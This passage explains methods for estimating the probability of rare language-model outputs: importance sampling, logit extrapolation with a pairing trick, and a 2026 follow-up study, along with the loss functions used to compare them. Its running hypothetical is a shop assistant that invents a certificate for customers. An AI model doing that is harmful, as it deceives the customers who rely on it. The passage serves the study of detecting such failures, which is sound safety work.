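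All these sampling methods estimate how often a behavior occurs in response to a given prompt. A behavior can also be rare because few prompts trigger it. The overall rate combines the two:

$$P(B)=\sum_x P(x)\,P(B\mid x)$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability that a customer sends prompt $x$. One assistant might invent a certificate in one reply out of 10,000, whatever the customer asks. Another might never do so except in response to one question in 10,000, when it always does. Both have the same overall rate. But importance sampling on an ordinary question could detect the problem in the first assistant and would find nothing in the second, however many replies the supplier drew.

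*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* studies outputs that few prompts produce, in a deliberately simple setting. The model always chooses its most probable next token, so a given prompt always produces the same output. Prompts consist of tokens drawn independently from a fixed distribution, such as common English words or fragments of computer code. The task is to estimate how often a random prompt makes the model choose one particular token.

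The study used three small models with one, two and four layers. The target tokens had probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, based on more than 4 billion random prompts, but each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Two methods used importance sampling, searching for prompts that favor the target token and then weighting them. Two others fitted a distribution to the model's internal values or logits on ordinary prompts and extended it to the region where the target token would have the highest logit, without searching for a prompt that produces it.

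One of these extrapolation methods splits each prompt's internal values into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real examples into 4 billion artificial ones, enough to detect probabilities near $10^{-9}$ if the parts are independent. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, but it fails when prompts that trigger the behavior are too hard to find. The study's example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

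In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* revisited the same models and tokens. Importance sampling often estimated exactly zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no prompt that triggered them. The pairing method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps, much as one in a million is the product of six chances of one in ten. It moves through the model's internal values toward those that make the model output the target token. Compared with the pairing method's estimates, its estimates were centered closer to the true values but were more scattered.

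Which method came out ahead depended on the cost of each kind of error. The earlier study's loss function, for a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, is

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1$$

The scoring rule gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. The pairing method did better under this rule because its overestimates were penalized lightly. When Parulekar and Liu penalized both errors about equally, their own method did better for the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied for the two-layer model. A developer checking for a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

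Each event in both studies is a single token, so neither study involves the wording of a reply. Parulekar and Liu also warn that some of the internal values their method explores may not correspond to any real prompt. These methods are therefore far from estimating how many of a shop's customers will ask a question that leads its assistant to invent a certificate. To estimate that, the supplier needs a realistic collection of customer questions, the estimated probability of the behavior for each one, and a forecast for the questions it has not collected.
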